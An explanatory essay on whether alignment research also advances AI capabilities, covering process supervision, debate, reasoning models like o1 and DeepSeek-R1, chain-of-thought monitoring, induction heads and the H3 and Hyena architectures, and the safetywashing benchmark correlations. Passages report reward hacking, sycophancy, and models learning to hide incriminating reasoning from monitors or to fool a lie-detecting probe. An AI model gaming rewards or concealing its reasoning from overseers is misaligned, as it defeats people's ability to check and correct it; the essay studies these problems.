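The experiment showed that judging steps is a good way to find correct solutions, but it did not test whether this is a good way to teach a model to produce them. The team used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem. They never used it to train GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, so the model writing those attempts was no better at mathematics than before.

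It is also unclear whether the paper was alignment research that happened to improve capabilities. In a talk for OpenAI, Lightman said he worked on a team called MathGen, which was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. The capability gain was therefore MathGen's goal, although the paper also had a co-author from the alignment side of the company, Leike.

### Critique and debate

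Labelling steps still requires a person who can follow each one, while critique and debate are meant for cases where nobody can. In critique, a model points out flaws in a piece of work, and a person checks those flaws instead of searching for them. In debate, two models defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the debate should reveal errors that the judge would have missed alone. Developers can use the judge's verdicts as rewards.

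There is much less evidence that these methods raise capabilities than there is for process supervision. *The case for a negative alignment tax* lists debate among the techniques that may help both safety and capabilities, citing a finding that non-expert models identify the truth better when the debaters are more persuasive. That finding is about the judge's accuracy, and it would become a capability gain only if somebody trained a model on the verdicts and the model got better at something else. Critiques may also have been useful as training material. The largest item in the mathematical text that Lightman and colleagues used to train their large models was about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data", though they didn't report what it contributed.

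Interest in the underlying problem has since grown. In 2025 an OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs and a grader has to judge the whole argument. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the host, Sonya Huang, credited the result to general-purpose techniques for using more computing power at answer time and for handling tasks that are hard to verify. Scalable oversight research deals with such tasks, but Huang was introducing her guests, and her remark doesn't establish that the techniques came from that research.

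### Did process supervision lead to today's reasoning models?

Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, sixteen months after the process supervision paper. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

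*The case for a negative alignment tax* presents o1 as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capabilities and alignment. It cites a roughly fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). If this account of o1 were right, o1 would be a clear case of oversight research producing a major jump in capabilities.

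OpenAI's account doesn't support the claim. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, without mentioning rewards for individual steps. It attributes the safety gain to teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them, which is closer to Constitutional AI than to process supervision. *o1 a technical primer* notes that OpenAI has kept the details secret, so outsiders don't know exactly how o1 works.

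OpenAI's credits for o1 list four of the process supervision paper's ten authors (Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Sutskever) as foundational contributors, along with two colleagues who helped build the paper's mathematical dataset. Chen, relaying TechCrunch's reporting for the Taiwanese site Anue, writes that people now see MathGen as a key force behind OpenAI's reasoning models.

OpenAI also used a learned scoring function to rank o1's attempts at math problems, just as Lightman's team had used its reward model. With 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, this raised o1's score from 74% to 93%. But OpenAI didn't say whether the function scored individual steps, and o1 had reached 74% without it. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that years of research had gone into the model and that a lot of it "didn't actually pan out". It is unclear whether process supervision was among the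 parts that worked.

*DeepSeek-R1* is better evidence because DeepSeek published its method. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company started from a pre-trained model and used no human demonstrations. It gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. The reward did not depend on whether individual reasoning steps were sound.

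The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares a model's attempts with one another. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek turned each reward *rᵢ* into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems have to be about as hard as the model can manage.

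R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and reported three problems. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check for correctness, since models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. And the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, which developers then have to retrain. DeepSeek still found the reward models good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman's team had shown. It added that its own failure didn't prove that the approach couldn't work.

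*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives much the same explanation, and suggests that rewarding every step might have prevented R1 from learning to correct itself. It also predicts that the recipe will be less adequate for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

R1 shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision, but not that OpenAI built o1 that way, or that o1 would have arrived as early without research on step-level feedback. DeepSeek published after o1 had shown that the approach could work, and some web pages in DeepSeek's pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The company partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on a small mathematics model released a month before o1. When trained with rewards for correct answers, that model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. The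 idea of training on outcomes was also older, as by 2022 a method called STaR was already fine-tuning models on whichever of their own reasoning chains led to correct answers.

Process supervision may have helped OpenAI build its reasoning models sooner by giving a team practice with reward models and mathematical data, but the case that it was their main cause is weak. The training method with the best public evidence behind it relies on problems whose solutions are easy to check, which is where scalable oversight is least needed.

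### When fixing the reward improves the product

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns the reward without doing the task. This is the cheating for high scores that Christiano described in his lectures. For a company, it is also a defect in the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that as training with the reward model for helpfulness continued, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same pattern in agents that act over many steps. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the process reward kept climbing while the actual success rate peaked and then fell. Two suggested causes were that the agent had drifted away from the kind of behaviour the reward model had learned from and that 10,000 attempts were too few.

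DeepSeek's main fix was to avoid learned rewards wherever a program could check the answer or a model could compare it with a known answer. For other tasks, it limited their use, applying preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

Other researchers have tried to make step-level rewards harder to exploit. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls reward hacking one of their most critical problems and human annotation prohibitively expensive. A program can replace the annotators by trying many continuations from a step and rating the step by how they turn out, but the computation required grows quickly as the search gets wider and deeper. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a variant, rStar-Math, in which the reward model learns to tell more promising reasoning paths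 from less promising ones without explicit labels for each step. Developers can update the reward model while the main model trains, which is supposed to reduce both hacking and cost.

A successful fix helps the product by preventing the kind of decline that DeepSeek saw on Codeforces and by letting developers keep training. *DeepSeek-R1* says that reinforcement learning is hard to scale up on tasks such as writing because reliable rewards are lacking, and expresses the hope that a robust reward model will solve this. A reward model that stayed accurate for 4,000 steps instead of 400 would let a company train ten times as long on such tasks. It is hard to see how an alignment researcher could make rewards more robust without also letting companies train for longer.

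The safety gain is less certain. Christiano warned that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and a company may be satisfied once its users stop noticing the cheating. Safety researchers also need to catch the hacks that leave the product looking fine.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Monitoring a model's chain of thought gives developers a safety reason to avoid some kinds of training. If the chain of thought is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answers, people can read it for signs of misbehavior, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI concluded that for this to work, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". A model penalized for what it writes there could learn to omit the incriminating reasoning without changing its behavior.

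This is in tension with the safety argument for process supervision. Lightman's team wanted to reward reasoning that people endorse, but monitoring works best if the model hasn't been taught which reasoning people like to see. OpenAI's rule might still allow rewards for a correct step in a proof, but it excludes a lot of feedback that would make the reasoning more pleasant or polite. The company also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, though it listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

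DeepSeek, by contrast, added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in the target language, equal to the share of words in that language. It did so because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent and had a small but ordinary alignment tax: coding scores fell slightly, while mathematics scores stayed about the same.

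The company also trained the model on a few thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning before reinforcement learning began. At that stage the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small number of examples. Further training raised it to 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished R1 scored 71.5%, still below R1-Zero's 75.8%. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute this gap to readability.

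DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. For harmlessness it scored the whole response, including the reasoning, which is the kind of training OpenAI had ruled out. A language reward also doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, because a model can write fluent English that has little to do with how it reached its answer. And if a future model reasons better in a shorthand nobody can follow, its developers will have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

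## Interpretability and the design of better networks

Interpretability researchers look beyond a model's written reasoning to study the computations inside its neural network that produce the model's behaviour. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer those computations in detail.

The main safety purpose of interpretability is to find problems that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. In an essay on the subject, Amodei called working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance". But understanding why a network works also helps engineers build a better one. The best documented case started with a small circuit that Anthropic researchers described in 2021.

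### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer's distinctive component is attention. An attention head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings in information from those with high weights. Each layer has many heads running in parallel.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If A was immediately followed by B and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

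This takes two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The second, the induction head itself, searches for a token whose record matches the current token. It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training.

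Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

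The team followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the team altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted to the same point. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the team called its overall case circumstantial.

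A later experiment adds causal evidence, though still in fairly small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then testing how well they predicted artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference in all three models.

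Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for this work and weren't proposing a better network. In-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long text, and a sudden change during training could produce dangerous behaviour as well as useful skills.

### From a circuit to a new layer

Attention gets expensive on long texts. Each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size:

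$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here *uᵢ* is the current input, *xᵢ* is the summary, *yᵢ* is the output, and training sets the matrices *A* to *D*. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, though, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using two toy tasks related to the induction-heads research. In the first, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs at once. For example, given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer "2".

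The team trained tiny two-layer models on both tasks and found that the existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, struggled. It concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. The team then designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

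*Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned transformations of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The shift model stores the last few tokens, and the diagonal model can hold information for the rest of the sequence.

In the example, when "2" arrives, the shift model still holds the "a" before it. The inner multiplication therefore passes "2" to the diagonal model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the stored "2". The shift model replaces the first head in the induction circuit, and the multiplications replace the search without comparing every pair of tokens.

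The table gives the toy-task scores alongside the perplexities of 125-million-parameter language models trained on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
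| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 solved the toy tasks and nearly matched the transformer on real text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest did better than the transformer. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

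### How much the interpretability contributed

The last column of the table is the most useful for judging the influence of interpretability. Gated State Spaces had failed the toy tasks, yet with two attention layers it also beat the transformer. H3 alone was 3.0 points ahead of Gated State Spaces alone, but the lead shrank to 0.2 in the hybrids, which were the best models. Two ordinary attention layers could apparently supply most of what H3 was designed to add.

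Other parts of the result also came from elsewhere. The faster text generation came from the running summary, which all state space models have. Fast training depended on FlashConv, an algorithm that the team wrote to suit graphics chips. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper on neural memory that Hinton co-wrote, and H3's multiplications came from an earlier form of attention that needs less computation. Olsson and colleagues gave the team a reason to think that these particular skills mattered for language, which helped it decide what to work on. That was a real contribution, but it is hard to say how long the team would have needed without it.

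The next design depended more openly on interpretability. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used what they called mechanistic interpretability benchmarks to identify three properties of attention that a replacement should keep. The layer's operation should depend on its input, its parameter count shouldn't grow in step with the length of the text, and it should be able to connect any two tokens, however far apart.

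Their layer, Hyena, alternates two cheap operations:

$$z^{\,n+1}_t = x^n_t \cdot (h^n * z^n)_t$$

The convolution, marked \*, adds up everything earlier in the text, with weights *h* that depend on distance. Multiplying the result by *x*, which comes from the input, makes the operation adapt to the text. A small neural network generates the weights, so a longer text needs no extra parameters. H3 is the special case with two rounds and a particular kind of weight.

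Poli and colleagues also made the toy tasks harder, which revealed weaknesses that didn't show up on short sequences. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time and H3 only 0.6%. They found that the designs ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on real text, so tests that need little compute could help predict the results of tests that need much more.

Hyena's main reported gain was matching transformer quality with 20% less training compute. At 355 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 9.2 against the transformer's 9.1, with about 18% fewer operations by the paper's own figures. There was almost no saving for the smallest models. On texts of 2,000 tokens, Hyena was no faster despite using fewer operations, because graphics chips ran it less efficiently. It became faster than a well-optimised version of attention only somewhere between 4,000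 and 8,000 tokens, though at 64,000 it was 100 times as fast.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, quotes the Hyena team as saying that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from research on how transformers work. The version of the Hyena paper dated 21 April 2023 has no such line in its acknowledgments. Its conclusion credits the interpretability benchmarks with guiding the design, a weaker claim that the experiments support.

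The toy tasks may have been more valuable than the H3 and Hyena layers. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned them into a general method for testing designs on small tasks that measure skills such as recall and compression. The researchers trained more than 500 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that scores on the small tasks correlated with performance at scale. They also used the method to find hybrids that improved on the transformer. A laboratory could use such tasks to discard bad ideas before paying for a large training run, even if it never used either layer.

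### What became of these designs by 2026

Neither layer replaced attention. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) predicts that full attention will remain central in frontier models for the foreseeable future, perhaps with some hybrid elements. A note added in May 2026 lists open models near the top of public leaderboards, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4. These models save computation by mixing full attention with forms of attention that cover only part of the text or a compressed version of it. None of the mixtures described in the note uses H3 or Hyena.

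State space models did survive in hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several, including Samba, Zamba and Falcon-H1, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites Nemotron 3 Super, a model for agents in which Nvidia combined a transformer with Mamba. Mamba is a state space design that Tri Dao, a lead author of H3, released with Albert Gu in December 2023. They simplified H3's block and again tested their design on an induction-heads task.

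The influence of Anthropic's circuit can be traced to a 2026 product, but it gets weaker at every step. Mamba's main advance was to let the input determine what the model keeps in its summary, and Nemotron's performance also depends on its data, size and post-training. The strategy of keeping a few attention layers has lasted better than H3, and in the original experiments it worked almost as well without H3.

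### One path or two

People who worry about interpretability's side effects often argue that understanding a network well enough to align it would also show researchers how to improve it. Suppose a tool let researchers understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, well enough to rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program. Alignment may require about that much understanding, but anyone who had it could also see which parts of the network were useful and which were wasteful, and could build a better one. On this view, interpretability is harmless today mainly because it doesn't work very well yet, and it will start to produce serious capability gains at about the time it becomes useful for safety.

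*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* similarly argues that current methods mostly explain behaviour after the fact, and that methods that did succeed for safety could well help capabilities too. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* goes further and predicts that the field will speed up capabilities more than safety. It bases this partly on the record of RLHF, which it says brought in more investment than its modest safety benefits could justify. That comparison is a bit loose, since RLHF is itself a way of training products, whereas somebody has to turn a finding about a circuit into a method before it improves anything.

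Those who doubt that interpretability has advanced capabilities say that nobody has produced an example of a state-of-the-art advance on which it had a decisive influence. Hyena is the usual answer, and *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, which raises concerns about these side effects, cites it in a footnote. But Hyena was state of the art only among language models without attention. A commenter on the same essay denied that interpretability had made any "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities" and warned against relying on papers that introduce a technique as evidence that it works. The warning is reasonable here, since the teams behind H3 and Hyena chose their own comparisons. Another commenter was willing to bet that interpretability had made such a contribution, because so many people in machine learning had read Chris Olah, who founded much of interpretability research.

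*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expressed doubt that H3 and Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, but took them as a sign that better understanding does lead to capability gains. A commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for their gains, but that none of those gains had lasted in leading models. The commenter attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat structure that researchers build in by hand. There are a few exceptions, including attention.

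The same commenter acknowledged the limits of this argument. Few ideas of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and one success could have a very large effect. For example, if one interpretability-inspired design in twenty transformed the field, there would still be about a 60% chance that the first ten all failed. A short run of failures can show that the typical effect is small, but it can't rule out a rare and important one.

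Even if interpretability had never advanced capabilities, it would count as differential progress only if it improved safety. Another commenter on the case study complained that interpretability had done as little for alignment as for capabilities, and knew of only one new alignment method that had come from it, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Someone else pointed to a similar technique that grew out of work on a small model trained to play Othello, but both sides had very few examples to cite.

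The critic also thought that capabilities researchers would gain more from any general insight, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a field that already has many ways to improve its systems gains little from one more, while a field with hardly any workable methods could gain a great deal. The critic advised studying a model's values specifically rather than networks in general. Defenders of broader work answered that targeted research can miss dangers nobody has thought of yet.

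The record-based view seems right about the past, as long as "no effect" means no large effect on leading models. It is weaker as a forecast, because the single-path view also predicts no large effect while interpretability remains immature. The two views predict different results only if interpretability starts solving important safety problems. If general performance is then no better than ordinary methods would have made it, that would be strong evidence against the single-path view.

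### Interpretability inside the training run

Such evidence could appear in training as well as in architecture. Developers could use interpretability to debug the training of a network they have already designed, choose its training data or supply part of its reward.

Induction heads show how debugging might work. One-layer models never form them, and in models that do, their formation causes a visible bump in the training loss. A developer who recognised the bump could check early in a run whether a new design was acquiring in-context learning, and stop the run if it wasn't. The developer would need to know how long to wait for the bump. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling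 the context roughly quadruples the wait.

If that held for full-size models, it would be a reason to begin training on short passages and lengthen them later. Developers already have another reason to do this, because attention takes less computation on short texts. The result still shows how hard it is to tell in advance who will benefit. It describes how a network learns, which might help a safety researcher anticipate sudden changes or a product team save money.

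To choose training data, researchers would first look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies a trait such as flattery. They could then score each training example by how strongly it produces the pattern and remove the highest-scoring ones. The same procedure, applied to a pattern for careful arithmetic, would identify examples to keep, and training on them would make the model better at mathematics.

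Interpretability could also supply rewards through a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A probe might estimate whether a model internally represents its own statement as false, and training could penalise the model for such statements. This would be commercially attractive for tasks whose answers are hard to check. But as with penalties on written reasoning, the model might learn to satisfy the probe while still making false statements, and the safety team would lose a way of detecting them. Safety and capabilities interests conflict here, because a product team would want to train on any signal that raises performance, while a safety team has good reason to keep some of its tools out of training.

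A convincing test of any of these uses would compare interpretability with the best ordinary substitute. Developers would train copies of one model with equal compute, giving one copy the interpretability signal and another the substitute, such as a classifier that reads only the text. Without this comparison, interpretability could get credit for a gain that the substitute would also have produced. H3, for example, would have looked much more important if Fu and colleagues hadn't also tried two attention layers with Gated State Spaces.

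Outsiders may not see such tests even if companies run them. Anyone can see that an open model's architecture doesn't include Hyena, but a debugging trick leaves no trace in the finished network, and a company that found a good one would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. The lack of public examples is therefore better evidence about architectures than about training.

The researchers' stated aims don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's researchers presented the induction-heads work as safety research. Some critics suspect that a team inside an AI company will feel pressure to produce insights that help its colleagues build better models, while others think the team sets its own direction. That dispute doesn't matter for H3, because the researchers who used Anthropic's finding to design a faster network worked at universities and had set out to narrow the gap with attention.

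## Measuring how much a safety method also raises capabilities

Nobody measured how much interpretability contributed to H3 and Hyena at the time, so working it out later took some investigation. When a safety method changes a model directly, researchers can measure the effect by comparing the model's scores on safety tests and ordinary tasks before and after the change.

### Testing safety and capability side by side

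In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that safety researchers measure how much a method improves a safety metric, and then how it affects something that tracks general capabilities, such as a vision model's accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) or an agent's reward in Atari games. The aim is to improve what they loosely called the safety-capabilities ratio.

In their anomaly-detection example, the metric is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. More accurate models tend to score better on this metric, so a researcher could train a more accurate network and truthfully report a safety gain that came only from the added accuracy. Like their model C, that network would be both safer and more capable.

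Suppose, for example, that each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection improves detection only as much as that trend predicts. A method that adds one point of accuracy and five of detection improves detection by 4.5 points more than the trend predicts.

The word "ratio" is best read loosely, because detection points and accuracy points are different units, and a method with no effect on accuracy would have an infinite ratio however little it improved safety. Reporting the two changes separately is more useful.

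The result also depends on what the researcher tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, which is harder to establish than whether it did so in one experiment. In the process-supervision experiment, for example, using the new reward model to choose among solutions made the final answers much more accurate, but testing only the model that wrote the solutions would have shown no capability gain.

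### Correlations across existing models

Before-and-after tests need a new experiment for every method. Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team that used existing models to examine the safety benchmarks themselves, which took less work. The team's paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined whether more capable models score better on these benchmarks. If they do, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

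The team began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its total under those weights:

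$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

This single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, the team compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

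where *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a correlation of 0.9, or 90%. The team reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. It also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the compute used in training, for the 21 chat models where it could estimate this.

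For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
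| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as rated by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to break the rules | −31.4% | −15.2% |
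| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capabilities closely. A company can expect a better TruthfulQA score from a larger model even if nobody there has worked on truthfulness. But the more capable chat models were worse at resisting sycophancy, so companies can't rely on ordinary progress to fix it.

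The results were hard to predict from a benchmark's subject. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation with capabilities was −37.3% for questions whose text leaves the answer open and 76.8% for versions that supply the missing information. The second set is included only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind reporting it as a measure of safety.

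The sign of a correlation shows whether a safety score rises or falls with capability, and its size shows how closely the two are related. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation as low, although at −49.9% it is further from zero than their 40% threshold. That description makes sense if the worry is that companies will pass off capability gains as safety, since greater capability lowers this score, but it makes less sense as a claim that the benchmark measures something separate from capability. The WMDP score is an extreme example, as it is a knowledge test scored in reverse.

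### A benchmark's correlation is not a method's effect

A correlation across models describes how benchmark scores change when the whole model changes, so it doesn't show what a particular safety method does to a particular model. The calibration results in *Safetywashing* illustrate this most clearly.

Ren and colleagues measured language models' calibration (how well their confidence matches how often they are right) in two common ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the correlation for root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error was only 20.1%. For vision models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

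The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. In a simplified version, let *c* be the model's confidence in an answer and *a(c)* the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The score is then the sum of two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

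The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone. The refinement term shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, regardless of its calibration.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, so the more accurate model looks five times better. This is why the Brier score tracks accuracy across models.

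Suppose a single model is 95% confident in its answers but right only 80% of the time. If a researcher rescales its confidence to 80% without changing any answers, its Brier score falls from 0.1825 to 0.16 entirely because of better calibration, and its accuracy stays at 80%. Her method has no capabilities externality, even though it improves a metric that has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score themselves, but it also weakens one of their harsher conclusions. They take the correlations of GPQA (77.7%) and QuALITY with capabilities as evidence that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged capabilities work. But an oversight experiment can use GPQA just as a source of hard questions, to test whether a non-expert judge does better after hearing a debate. The correlation shows that stronger models answer more of the questions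 unaided, not whether debate makes a model stronger.

Ren and colleagues distrust safety benchmarks that don't control for capability, even though researchers could agree to hold the model constant when they compare safety methods. They say that norms like this have been weak. Early work on making image classifiers robust to corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer metrics with the control built in, such as RMS calibration error.

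A low or negative correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a method won't raise them, either. Teaching a model to check its reasoning more carefully, for example, might reduce sycophancy and also make the model better at mathematics. The −66.8% correlation for sycophancy wouldn't reveal that improvement, so the method itself would have to be tested.

### Newer studies of the correlations

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old. Several studies have since looked at newer or larger groups of models, but none repeats the original study exactly.

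In the broadest study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. A reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test, which gives some support to using a single capabilities score to compare models. But benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with one another. A company with several bias or refusal tests to choose from could therefore report quite different progress depending on its choice.

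Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias, which fits the earlier result for BBQ's informative questions. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks about the same concept. Part of the high correlation for TruthfulQA could therefore come from its multiple-choice format, since most of the tests behind the *Safetywashing* capabilities score are also multiple-choice.

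For agents, how closely a safety score tracks general capabilities depends heavily on the metric. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, when the metric averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only accuracy on safe records. They also found that a program that calls every record unsafe would get 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, ahead of five of the 21 real models. A researcher who used that score to measure safety in Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison could therefore report an improvement when a model had only become more likely to call records unsafe.

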